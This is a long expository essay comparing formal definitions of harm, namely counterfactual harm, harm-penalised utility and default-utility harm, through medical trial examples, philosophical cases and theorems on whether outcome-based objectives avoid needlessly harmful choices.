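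Among women, the survey lowers the upper limit to zero. Of every 100 women, 70 choose the drug, and about 19 of these survive. If all 100 took it, 49 would survive, so the other 30 survivors must be the 30 women who avoid the drug, and it would kill none of them. If none of the 100 took it, 21 would survive, and the women who avoid it account for all 21 (70% of 30). None of the women who choose the drug would have lived without it, so it cannot have killed any of them either.

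Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man faces a dilemma. They suggest looking for a marker that identifies the men the drug would kill. If doctors withheld the drug from those 21 men in a hundred, it would cure 49 of the remaining 79, or 62%, and 70 men in a hundred would survive in total.

Mueller and Pearl also criticise a common medical statistic, the number needed to treat, the number of patients who must take a drug to prevent one more death. Researchers usually compute it as one divided by the average effect, which gives 3.6 for men. They divide one by the probability of benefit instead, which gives about 2. Treating 3.6 men produces, on average, one more survivor overall. Treating two men saves, on average, one who would have died, but also kills 0.4 who would have lived.

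### The patient's choice as an ordinary characteristic

Dawid and Senn reply that a patient's choice of treatment is a characteristic like age or blood pressure, and that a doctor who knows it should use it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, work through the figures for men. Mueller and Pearl's comparison with the standard method was unfair because they had used the survey only in their counterfactual analysis. When the standard method also uses the survey, it detects the danger and shows which men are at risk.

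The calculation requires only averages. Of every 100 men, 49 survive if all take the drug. Of the 70 who would choose it, 70% survive, which is also 49 men, so none of the 30 who would avoid it would survive if they took it. The same subtraction gives the other survival rates that the survey does not show directly.

| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose it | 70% | 0% |
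| Men who would avoid it | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose it | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it | 100% | 70% |

A doctor maximising survival should give the drug to all women, including those who would avoid it, and only to those men who would choose it. Of every hundred women, 49 would then survive, compared with 40 if they chose for themselves. Of every hundred men, 70 would survive, compared with 49 if all took the drug. Mueller and Pearl expected the same 70 from a new marker, but the men's own choices, which were already in their data, work equally well as a marker.

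This solution depends on several assumptions that Mueller and Pearl's analysis also needs. People in the trial and the survey must come from the same population, and a drug must have the same effect on someone who chooses it as on someone assigned to it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on these assumptions, because trials select patients by strict health criteria and taking part can change how patients respond. Also, once men hear that avoiding the drug was a sign that it would kill them, they may choose for different reasons, and their choices may stop being a reliable guide.

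The example is also extreme, because every man who chose the drug would have died without it and every man who avoided it would have died on it. Sarvet and Stensrud remark that these patients were "exceptionally adept" at avoiding certain death. They show that trial and survey data can determine the exact probability of harm only in cases like this, where at least one option has a certain outcome among those who would choose the treatment, and at least one does among those who would avoid it.

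### How far the two methods agree

In a commentary on Sarvet and Stensrud's first article, Mueller and Pearl called the counterfactual approach "vital for effective decision-making policies". Sarvet and Stensrud replied with a theorem for treatments and outcomes that each have two possible values. Data can prove harm within a group only when more of its members die with the treatment than without it. So if trial data alone prove that a treatment kills some patients who would otherwise have lived, they also show that it increases deaths on average. If trial and survey data together prove it, they show an increase in deaths on average among those who would choose the treatment or among those who would avoid it. The converse of each result also holds.

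Another result in the rejoinder applies when survey data determine a positive probability of harm that the trial could not. In that case, once the doctor knows which treatment a patient would choose, either the probability of harm or the probability of benefit must be zero. She should treat if the probability of harm is zero and not treat if the probability of benefit is zero, so the size of λ does not affect this choice as long as λ is zero or more.

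People can agree about whether harm exists and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a doctor knows the men's figures but cannot find out which treatment her patient would have chosen. Dawid and Senn recommend the drug because it raises his chance of recovery from 21% to 49%. Mueller and Pearl do not state a decision rule, but Dawid and Senn take them to favour treating only when B > (1 + λ)H. With B = 0.49 and H = 0.21, a doctor following that rule would withhold the drug whenever λ is above 1.33, and 28 more men in every hundred would die.

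The theorem also covers only harm that the data can prove. In the two-treatment example, neither method would detect harm from trial data alone, because the conclusion that, out of every hundred patients, treatment 2 kills ten who would have lived untreated depends on assuming that the allergy is independent of robustness. A doctor with good biological reasons to believe that assumption still has to decide whether those ten deaths should count for more, and the theorem does not help her decide.

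In an expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues describe the whole dispute as a disagreement about λ, which Dawid and Senn set to zero and Mueller and Pearl allow to be positive. This summarises the decision rules fairly, but Dawid and Senn also object to the quantities that λ multiplies. Mueller and Pearl compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which help mathematicians solve problems about real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud respond that mathematicians have often looked for proofs that avoid imaginary numbers. The comparison suits the case of equal weights, where B and H can appear in the working and leave only survival rates in the answer. It fits less well when λ is positive, because H then remains in the answer.

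### Is harm aversion an omission bias?

In psychology, omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act. Sarvet and Stensrud identify this asymmetry in a scoring rule by the statisticians Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang. The rule gives a higher score to withholding a drug from a patient it would kill than to giving it to a patient it would save. Each decision saves one life, so Sarvet and Stensrud see no obvious reason to value them differently. The rule does so because it counts only giving the drug as "doing" something.

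An invented vaccination choice shows how to convert such an attitude into a value of λ. Suppose that a disease kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and that a vaccine prevents the disease completely but has fatal side effects of its own. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. If the most that a parent will tolerate is v deaths in 10,000, then, ignoring the very few children whom both the disease and the vaccine would kill,

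1 + λ = 10 / v

A parent who will tolerate up to 9 deaths in 10,000 from a vaccine has a λ of about 0.1, one who will tolerate 5 has a λ of 1, and one who will tolerate only 1 has a λ of 9. A parent who refuses any vaccine that could kill has no finite λ. If a vaccine killed 6 in 10,000, a parent with a λ of 1 would refuse it and leave the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of death instead of 6 in 10,000.

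Such refusals can have causes other than harm aversion. Parents may distrust the figures, or expect to feel more guilt if the vaccine kills their child than if the disease does. Guilt is bad for the parent, but it is not a reason to think the child is better off unvaccinated.

The strongest evidence of bias would be a preference that changes when the same choice is described differently, and the harm penalty can produce one. When treatment 2 is the only drug and no treatment is the default, a system with a λ of 4 leaves patients untreated, because its λ is above 3. If treatment 2 becomes standard care and therefore the default, it scores 0.8. Leaving patients untreated then scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.4 = −1.1, because it counts as harming the 40 in a hundred whom the drug would have saved. The system now recommends the drug, although the patients, the drug and the survival rates are the same.

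Defenders of harm aversion can answer that the asymmetry is a moral judgement about causing death. Learning more facts usually corrects a mistake, but a doctor who knows every survival rate may still prefer treatment 1 because she does not want to kill a patient who would have recovered. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, and for them the default matters because it determines which deaths count as the doctor's doing. On this reading, changing the default from no treatment to standard care changes what the hospital has undertaken to do for its patients, so the recommendation should change too.

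This answer is more convincing for a doctor's own conduct than for public policy. Sarvet and Stensrud accept that patients are free to hold such beliefs, but object to a regulator imposing them on everyone by using quantities that nobody can observe. A patient who wants only to survive has good reason to object if his doctor withholds a drug that would improve his chances, even if she is reluctant to cause a death. A patient who shares her view and would accept a lower chance of survival to avoid being killed by a drug does not have the same reason to object.

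### What each position costs

We can see the drawback of each position by varying how many patients are allergic to treatment 2. As before, treatment 1 saves 80 in 100 patients and kills nobody, and half of the allergic patients would have recovered without treatment.

| Allergic patients per 100 | Survivors on treatment 2 | Killed by treatment 2 who would have lived untreated | λ above which treatment 1 scores higher | Lives lost by choosing treatment 1 |
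|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 81 | 9.5 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 95 | 2.5 | 6 | 15 |

Maximising expected utility looks worst in the first two rows. When 20 patients are allergic, the rule gives the same score to a drug that kills ten people who would have recovered and a drug that kills none. When 19 are allergic, it selects treatment 2, which results in one more survivor per hundred patients but kills between nine and ten who would have recovered.

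Harm aversion looks worst in the last row. A hospital with a λ of 10 would choose treatment 1, and 15 more patients in every hundred would die so that it could avoid killing two or three who would have lived. Those 15 would have a strong complaint, even if nobody could identify them.

A hospital could avoid these extra deaths by choosing the treatment with the highest survival rate and considering harm only to break ties. It would then prefer treatment 1 in the first row, as Richens and colleagues say doctors do. But exact ties are rare, and one more survivor per hundred patients would make the hospital switch to treatment 2.

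## Measuring harm against a default utility and every available option

Treatment 1 harms nobody when measured against no treatment. But 20 of every 100 patients who take it die, and 16 of those 20 would have lived on treatment 2. The families of those 16 could reasonably complain that the doctor chose the wrong drug. *Quantifying Harm*, which Beckers and colleagues presented at a conference in 2023 and expanded in 2026, proposes a measure of harm that includes these 16 deaths. The measure compares an action with every available alternative, uses a broader test of causation, and ignores losses that leave a person above a default level of well-being.

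### Causes and contrasts

The but-for test counts an event as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when a backup cause would otherwise have produced the same outcome, as the rebels would have in the drone example. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so the but-for test wrongly implies that the heart attack did not cause his death.

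Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation by Halpern that avoids this result, and they adapt it to compare one action with another. Action x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if

- x and o actually happen;
- o′ would have happened with x′ in place of x, perhaps with some other variables kept at their actual values;
- no smaller part of x meets these conditions by itself.

In the Batman case, the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead when it struck. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If we keep nothing fixed, the definition reduces to the but-for test.

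### The formula

To turn this into a measure of harm, Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a utility u(o) and add a default utility d. An outcome can count as a harm only if its utility is below d. Suppose that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′. The harm of x relative to that alternative is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

The harm of x is the largest value of this expression over all the alternatives, or zero if no alternative passes the causal test.

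Because the formula takes a minimum, it measures harm as how far a person falls short of the default or of the best available outcome, whichever is lower. For example, surgery may offer only temporary relief from a disease. If the default is full health, a patient whose operation succeeds is still below it, but the surgeon has not harmed him, because no alternative would have been better.

Beckers and colleagues illustrate the formula with a $100 restaurant bill. The waiter's utility is his tip divided by 100, and the default is 0.2 because a 20% tip is customary. Suppose Alice can tip at most $5. If she gives all $5, she does not harm the waiter, although he gets less than the default. If she gives $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more causes no harm, while a $5 tip causes a harm of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. Maximising the waiter's utility would require her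 to tip all $30.

When the outcome is uncertain, Beckers and colleagues average the harm over the possible background factors. They also consider distorting the probabilities and adding a penalty for harm to particular groups. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) discusses how to write safety requirements that a checker could verify against a model of the world. It calls Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm "an appealing starting point" and describes the default as the expected or normal utility in a given situation.

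In simple cases, this measure is closely related to counterfactual harm. Richens and colleagues show how to derive the definition used by Beckers and colleagues from their own when there is one action, one outcome and no uncertainty. They compute counterfactual harm against every possible default action and take the largest result. The action is harmful under Beckers and colleagues' definition if that result is above zero and the person ends up below the default utility.

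### Medication or surgery

The default utility can determine which action is least harmful. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take medication that keeps him stable without curing him (utility 0.5). Surgery would cure him completely (utility 1) with probability 1 − p and kill him (utility 0) with probability p. The expected utility of surgery is 1 − p, which is higher than that of medication whenever p is below 0.5.

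Suppose first that the patient regards anything less than full health as unacceptable, so that d = 1. If surgery would have cured him, medication leaves him 0.5 worse off, so the expected harm of medication is 0.5(1 − p). If he dies in surgery, he loses the 0.5 that medication would have given him, so the expected harm of surgery is 0.5p. Surgery is again the better choice when p is below 0.5. Beckers and colleagues give the expected harms as 0.5 for medication and p for surgery, which are the shortfalls from the default without the limit in their formula, but the ranking is the same.

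Now suppose the patient has taken the medication for years and is used to his condition, so d = 0.5. The expected harm of medication falls to zero while that of surgery is still 0.5p, so medication now minimises expected harm. (The paper mistakenly assigns the 0.5p to medication.) Beckers and colleagues think this captures a sensible idea, that one should not risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed.

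But the rule gives the same answer however small the risk is. If surgery killed one patient in a thousand and cured the other 999, a system that minimised expected harm with d = 0.5 would still prescribe medication, because gains above the default do not count. The harm penalty of Richens and colleagues allows benefits to outweigh harm. With medication as the default action, surgery has 999 times as much expected benefit as expected harm, so a harm-averse system would recommend it for any λ below 998.

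### The two treatments again

In the two-treatment example, Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at that of a cured patient, because such effective treatments exist. Each death then falls 1 short of the default, and expected harm is the share of patients whose death the action causes. The following results are calculated from the six patient types, per 100 patients.

- **Treatment 1** leaves 20 dead, all of them resistant to it and not robust. Sixteen are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have lived on it. The other four would have died under every option, and treatment 1 had no effect on the disease that killed them. The harm is 16%.
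- **Treatment 2** also leaves 20 dead. Ten are robust and would have lived untreated. Six are not robust but would have lived on treatment 1. The remaining four would have died whatever the doctor did, but the drug killed them before the disease could, as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball. The harm is 20%.
- **No treatment** leaves 50 dead. One drug or the other would have saved all of them except the same four patients, so the harm is 46%. Beckers and colleagues do not calculate this figure, but it follows from their method.

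This measure therefore matches the doctors' preference for treatment 1, but for a different reason. Under Richens and colleagues' measure, the difference between the drugs comes from the ten robust patients whom treatment 2 kills, whereas with a default utility and the full range of alternatives, it comes entirely from the four patients whom nobody could have saved.

The two drugs differ in harm only because of pre-emption. If we replace the broader definition of causation with the but-for test, both have a harm of 16% and tie again. In general, when patients either live or die and the default is life, but-for harm measured against all the alternatives equals the death rate minus the share of patients whom no option would save. That share is the same for every action, so minimising this kind of harm is equivalent to maximising survival.

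The harm to the four patients also depends on how treatment 2 works, and Beckers and colleagues do not write out the equations. Their figures are correct if the disease would still have killed these patients on treatment 2 without the allergic reaction. Suppose instead that treatment 2 clears the disease in everybody, and that the allergic reaction is a separate effect. One of the four patients has died of the disease on treatment 1. If we hold fixed the fact that no allergic reaction killed him and switch him to treatment 2, the drug clears the disease and he lives. By the definition, giving him treatment 1 rather than treatment 2 has now caused his death too, and both treatments have a harm of 20%. The survival rates and the patient types are unchanged, so the preference for treatment 1 depends on a biological detail that doesn't affect who lives.

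### How harm depends on the other options

Because the formula uses the best alternative for each patient, the harm of a treatment depends on what else the doctor could have prescribed. The table shows the percentage of patients harmed when some options are unavailable, under the original assumption about how treatment 2 works.

| Available options | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
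| All three | 46% | 16% | 20% |
| No treatment and treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | – |
| No treatment and treatment 2 | 40% | – | 20% |
| Treatments 1 and 2 | – | 16% | 20% |

If treatment 2 did not exist, treatment 1 would harm nobody. Its harm rises to 16% when treatment 2 comes on the market, although neither the drug nor its patients have changed. If a company then introduced a perfect cure, the harm of treatment 1 would rise to 20%, the same as treatment 2's, because the four patients whom nothing could previously save would now have an alternative.

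Richens and colleagues object that medical researchers usually measure a drug's harm by comparing the rate of bad outcomes with the rate in a control group, not with the rate if every patient had received the best drug for them. If treatment 1 works less well than treatment 2 for some patients, doctors call it less effective for them, and call it harmful only if those patients do worse than they would have without treatment. Richens and colleagues accept that comparing with the best alternative may suit a doctor who can observe everything relevant about a patient and is expected to choose accordingly.

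The two descriptions suit different questions. A patient deciding whether to take a drug at all wants to know what it might do to him, and the launch of a rival drug does not change that. A hospital reviewing a death wants to know whether its doctors had a better option, so it makes sense for the answer to change when a new drug arrives. But the measure goes further than any ordinary review would, because it counts 16 deaths against treatment 1 even though the doctor could not have identified the patients who needed treatment 2.

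The person who builds the model also partly chooses the list of options. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast-moving river. Veronica has harmed Betty if the model includes a way to rescue her without breaking her arm and the default is that Betty is safe and uninjured, but not if the only alternative in the model is to let her drown. Beckers and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about which model is right, and say their method at least shows what the disagreement is about.

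### The dispute over defaults

Beckers and colleagues find it "highly problematic" to measure harm against no treatment, because a hospital that treated nobody would then count as causing no harm. By that measure, treating nobody would be preferable to giving treatment 2, although 30 more patients in every hundred would die.

That is a good objection to minimising expected harm alone, which Richens and colleagues do not propose. Their harm-penalised utility also counts the patients whom treatment 2 saves, and it still ranks that treatment above no treatment for any λ below 3. For a larger λ the objection applies in full. It also applies to a system that measures harm against the default utility and minimises harm alone, as the example of medication and surgery shows. When d = 0.5, a hospital that never operated would harm nobody, so such a system would favour never operating, however safe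 the surgery.

Beckers and colleagues have another objection to default actions. A doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is zero, even though the drug harmed the patient. A default utility avoids this problem because it need not be the utility of any particular action.

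Richens and colleagues reply that the right default action depends on the question being asked. Here the question is what the drug did to the patient, so one should compare it with no treatment, even though the guidelines recommend the drug. If a doctor neglects her duty to prescribe treatment 1, the default is treatment 1, and the expected harm of her inaction is 0.3. A passing stranger has no duty to treat the patient, so the default is to do nothing, and the expected harm of the same inaction is zero. The stranger has failed to benefit the patient, which may also be wrong.

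Neither side offers a general procedure for choosing its default. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. They think people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may have different default utilities in mind. Richens and colleagues object that it is easy to pick a default utility that gives the answer one already wanted, but this objection applies equally to default actions.

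Some evidence suggests that people judge outcomes against a level that depends on the context. Beckers and colleagues cite an experiment by Rigoli and colleagues in which participants chose between monetary gambles in a low-value or a high-value context. Participants chose differently in the two contexts even when the possible payments and their probabilities were identical, and even though the experimenters had told them that the context did not affect the odds. Rigoli and colleagues concluded that the context changed the participants' utilities. Beckers and colleagues reply that the context could just as well have changed the participants' default, and suggest further experiments to distinguish the two explanations.

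### Failing to benefit

A definition of harm also has to distinguish harming people from failing to help them. In the standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so a simple comparative account implies that Batman has harmed him, which seems absurd.

Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at the level of having no clubs. Robin does not fall below that level when Batman keeps the clubs, so he is not harmed. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs at the start of every season, the default may be higher, and keeping the clubs may then harm him. Similarly, they count a missing tip as a harm to a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdicts by changing the default action. Alice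 does not normally give Bob golf clubs, so keeping hers does him no harm. If she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for a set, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

The two methods give different results when somebody else is involved. Richens and colleagues imagine that Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who knows nothing about this, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. The robbery should count as a harm, so the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after being robbed. But Bob would not have been robbed if Alice had given him the clubs, so by the same default Alice has harmed him too.

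Suppose that Bob's utility is 0 if Eve robs him, 1 if he has no clubs and Eve leaves him alone, and 2 if he has the clubs. With a default utility of 1, the harm of Alice's choice is min(1, 2) − 0 = 1, the same as the harm of Eve's. A default action can differ from person to person, so Richens and colleagues can say that Alice is expected only to keep her own property and Eve is expected not to steal. A default utility is set for Bob, so it cannot express what he is entitled to expect from each of them.

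Beckers and colleagues also reject the assumption that every improvement is either a benefit or the removal of a harm. They replace the single default with an interval from d_h to d_b. Outcomes below d_h can be harms, outcomes above d_b can be benefits, and outcomes in between are neither. For instance, guests at a child's birthday party may be expected to bring a gift worth $15 to $20. A guest who could afford any gift up to $25 harms the child by bringing a $10 gift, benefits the child by bringing a $25 gift, and does neither by bringing a $17 gift.

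Using an interval matches how people talk about gifts and tips, but differences in benefit minus harm no longer always equal differences in average utility. If utility is the price of the gift, the $10 gift has a harm of 5 and the $25 gift has a benefit of 5. Benefit minus harm therefore differs by 10 between the two gifts, while utility differs by 15, because the $5 between the two ends of the interval counts as neither harm nor benefit. As a result, a trial can no longer always measure expected benefit minus expected harm. Beckers and colleagues also do not say how much benefit should make up for a unit of harm, so a designer would still need something like λ.

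### Which facts to keep fixed

Both groups can explain why Alice harms Bob by stealing his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that allows us to hold fixed the fact that Eve did not rob Bob. If Alice had not stolen the clubs either, Bob would have kept them, so her theft caused his loss.

Richens and colleagues get the same answer from the direct harm described earlier. Its general form is path-specific harm, which follows the effects of an action along some causal arrows and not others:

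h_g(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā,g = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The set g contains the arrows along which switching to the default action may have an effect. Y_ā,g is the outcome the person would have after this switch if every arrow outside g still carried its actual value. When g includes every arrow, the harm measured is ordinary counterfactual harm. To measure the direct harm of Alice's theft, g leaves out the arrow from Alice's action to Eve's.

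The calculation is the same for both groups, but Richens and colleagues let the person asking the question choose the arrows. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives a modeller too much freedom to get the result she wants, and ask for a principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues respond that statisticians already make such choices. In a badly designed trial, for example, the untreated patients might get extra nursing care. A researcher can ask how much better the treated patients did overall, or how much the drug helped once the difference in nursing is removed. Both questions are legitimate, and the definition of a treatment effect does not determine which one to ask.

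Beckers and colleagues don't need to make such a choice, because their definition searches through all the facts that one could keep fixed. Richens and colleagues argue that this search finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer can swim out to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot dead.

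The soldier would have died whatever the officer did, but the sharpshooter waiting for a rescue attempt did not in fact shoot. If we keep that fact fixed and imagine the officer swims out, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier survives. By the definition, the officer's decision therefore caused the death and counts as a harm. The same step gives the right answer for the thief, but the definition has no rule for when a designer should trust it. Richens and colleagues conclude that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

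A related problem arises when an action prevents something worse. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car on the motorway. The software is designed to give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but the car will crash in eight, so the software steers it into the safety fence. Bob is injured, with a utility of 0.5. If the car had not swerved, his injury would have been much worse, with a utility of 0. But we can hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car, in which case Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, with a utility of 1. If the default utility is 1, the swerve therefore has a harm of 0.5.

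To handle such cases, Beckers and colleagues distinguish harm from strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not in fact have left the person worse off. The swerve is a harm but not a strict harm, and the manufacturer can use this to justify the swerve. Bob may reply that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both collisions. If the model includes the option of alerting him and Bob is right about his driving, the swerve is a strict harm.

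In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues leave this extra condition out of the formula because it rarely matters, but note that it could be restored. It does matter for the car. If the only options are to swerve or do nothing, doing nothing has a harm of min(1, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5, the same as swerving, so a car that minimised harm without the condition would have no reason to prefer the minor injury to the severe one. With the condition, the harm of swerving is zero and the car swerves. The condition does not help the officer, because the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had attempted the rescue.

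Another counterexample from Richens and colleagues concerns harm that somebody later repairs. Bob has $1. Alice steals K dollars from him by hacking his credit card, and Eve feels sorry for him and gives him K dollars. Bob still has $1, so if that is the default, Alice has not harmed him. To find a harm of K, the default would have to be at least 1 + K dollars, so it would have to rise with the amount Alice decided to steal. Path-specific harm gives K by comparing what happened with a case in which Alice steals nothing and Eve still pays. Ordinary counterfactual harm would also be zero here, so the advantage of path-specific harm depends on being free to choose the path.

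The expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* does not discuss these counterexamples. They suggest that a default utility is a poor way to judge what each person did when several people affect the same outcome. It still gives sensible results for tips and gifts, where only one person's action matters.

### Can a computer calculate it?

Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harmed someone is DP-complete. Problems in the class DP combine two tasks, which here are finding an alternative action and a set of fixed facts that would have led to a better outcome, and confirming that no smaller part of the action would be enough. Computing the amount of harm is complete for a related class, FP^NP[log n]. Both results mean that the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 variables there are about a million possible sets of facts to keep fixed,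 and with 50 there are more than a thousand trillion.

Beckers and colleagues do not expect this to be a serious obstacle. They think most models used to assess harm will have few variables with few possible values, so a computer can check every combination. Large policy models may include many people who are alike in the relevant ways, which would reduce the computation. They also say the but-for test is often enough, and it requires only checking each alternative action.

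Richens and colleagues are less optimistic. Even their model of aripiprazole has a continuous range of doses and symptom scores, and real clinical decisions involve many outcomes and often a sequence of treatments. They point out that people turn to machine learning precisely when there are too many possibilities to list.

The dose model is a weak example of the objection, because it has one action and one outcome, with no other variables to keep fixed. A programmer could approximate the harm by comparing a few hundred doses. The objection is stronger for systems that act repeatedly and affect many things at once. The but-for test would make the calculation manageable, but it would also bring back the tie between the two drugs.

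## Whether objectives based only on outcomes must select harmful policies

Richens and colleagues also give a general argument for the harm penalty. They claim that a factual objective, which scores only the action, the circumstances and the outcome, cannot reliably avoid needless harm, however carefully a designer chooses the scores. They base this on three theorems about what different objectives select when the environment changes.

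### Strictly harmful actions

People who want to avoid harm may disagree about λ, so the theorems use a standard that anyone with a positive λ should accept. An action a is strictly harmful for patients with characteristics x if some alternative a′ has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm:

E[U | a′, x] ≥ E[U | a, x] and E[h | a′, x] < E[h | a, x]

Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available, because both have an expected utility of 0.8 and only treatment 2 has any expected harm. If the only alternative is no treatment, treatment 2 is not strictly harmful, because leaving patients untreated has a lower expected utility.

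An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if at least one policy that maximises it sometimes selects a strictly harmful action. Expected utility is strictly harmful in the two-treatment example because it gives both drugs the same score, so a policy can maximise it and still choose the strictly harmful drug.

A small improvement in outcomes can be enough to keep a treatment from counting as strictly harmful. In the earlier variant, where 19 patients in a hundred are allergic, treatment 2 is no longer strictly harmful because it saves one more patient than treatment 1.

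### The harm penalty passes the test

Theorem 2 is the earlier result that a system maximising expected harm-penalised utility with a positive λ never selects a strictly harmful action, whatever the utility function, default action or environment. The proof takes one step. If a is strictly harmful, the alternative a′ has at least as much expected utility and a smaller penalty, so

E[U | a′, x] − λ · E[h | a′, x] > E[U | a, x] − λ · E[h | a, x]

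and a cannot have the highest score. The proof takes for granted that the system calculates expected harm correctly, which requires the right causal model.

### Expected utility fails at exact ties

Theorem 3 concerns a system that maximises the patient's own expected utility. It has one condition, which Richens and colleagues call outcome dependence. For any two of the actions in question, the best outcome under one must be better for the patient than the worst outcome under the other:

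max_y U(a_i, x, y) > min_y U(a_j, x, y)

A patient meets this condition if they would rather live untreated than die on the drug, and would rather live on the drug than die untreated. The condition fails only for a patient who prefers one action so strongly that no outcome could change that preference, and a doctor could advise that patient without any survival figures.

The theorem also covers shifts in the outcome distribution, which are changes in the background factors that affect the outcome or in the equation that computes the outcome from its causes. If the patient's utility depends on the outcome under the default action and one other action, some shift makes expected utility a strictly harmful objective.

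To prove this, Richens and colleagues construct an environment in which each action can lead only to the best or worst outcome. They choose the probabilities so that both actions have the same expected utility, and make each person's outcomes under the two actions independent. For example, suppose that 50 of 100 patients would live untreated and 50 would live on a drug. If the outcomes are independent, the drug saves 25 patients and kills 25 who would have lived untreated. The drug therefore has an expected harm of 0.25, and no treatment, as the default, has none. Their expected utilities are equal, so a system that maximises expected utility might prescribe the drug.

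This argument depends on the tie. No alternative can have higher expected utility than the action that maximizes it, so expected utility is strictly harmful only at exact ties. Dawid and Senn could accept the theorem without changing their rule, since they see no reason to prefer one of two treatments with the same survival rate.

A designer who wants to avoid the drug in this example can add a small bonus for choosing the default. With only two actions, the resulting objective is never strictly harmful. It selects the drug only when the drug has the higher expected utility, and otherwise selects the default, which harms nobody. The bonus depends only on the action, so the objective is still factual.

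### Every factual objective fails somewhere

A bonus for the default does not help a system choose between two drugs. Theorem 4 relies on this to cover every factual objective J, including those adjusted to discourage harm. If the patient's utility is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions, some shift makes J strictly harmful.

The proof relies on changing a drug's expected harm without changing any survival rate. The table shows how this works for a drug with which 80 of 100 patients survive, compared with 50 of 100 without treatment. In the table, m can take any value from −10 to 10.

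| Patients per 100 | Live on the drug | Die on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Would live untreated | 40 + m | 10 − m |
| Would die untreated | 40 − m | 10 + m |

The rows always add up to 50 and the columns to 80 and 20, so m doesn't affect the results of a trial. But the drug harms 10 − m patients. Setting m to 0 gives treatment 2, 10 gives treatment 1, and −10 gives the imaginary treatment 3.

Richens and colleagues start from an environment in which the default and two drugs all have the same expected utility, and both drugs have the same expected harm. They then make two new versions, raising the harm of drug A in the first and lowering it in the second, without changing the survival rates or the harm of drug B. To avoid strict harm, an objective must prefer drug B in the first version and drug A in the second. A factual objective must rank the drugs the same way in both, because its score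 depends only on how often each outcome follows each action. It therefore selects the more harmful drug in at least one version.

If the drugs have different expected harms, the proof makes them equal by mixing the more harmful drug with the default. For example, if drug A has an expected harm of 0.2 and drug B has one of 0.1, tossing a coin between drug A and the default has an expected harm of 0.1. The proof then uses this mixture in place of drug A.

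In both cases the proof limits the system to two options and removes the default as a separate option. This matters because an objective that always scores the default highest is factual, yet it is never strictly harmful when the default is available. Such an objective is an exception to the theorem as worded, but it is of little use in medicine because a system that followed it would never treat anyone.

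### Two worlds with the same trial results

The two-treatment example can show the problem with all three options available. In a hypothetical second world, the drugs have swapped mechanisms. Treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and kills the 20% who are allergic to it, while treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest.

Suppose a designer in the original world discourages treatment 2 by scoring survival as 1, a death on treatment 1 as 0 and a death on treatment 2 as −0.5. Richens and colleagues consider this kind of markdown as a way to build harm aversion into a factual objective. The table compares this scoring with harm-penalised utility at λ = 1.

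| | Original world | Swapped world |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors per 100 untreated, on treatment 1 and on treatment 2 | 50, 80, 80 | 50, 80, 80 |
| Killed by treatment 1 who would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Killed by treatment 2 who would have lived untreated | 10 | 0 |
| Designer's score for treatments 1 and 2 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.7 |
| Harm-penalised utility of treatments 1 and 2 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.8 |

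The designer's objective selects treatment 1 in both worlds, but treatment 1 is strictly harmful in the swapped world. Reversing the markdown would cause the same mistake in the original world instead. Any factual objective that prefers either drug to no treatment fails in at least one of the two worlds.

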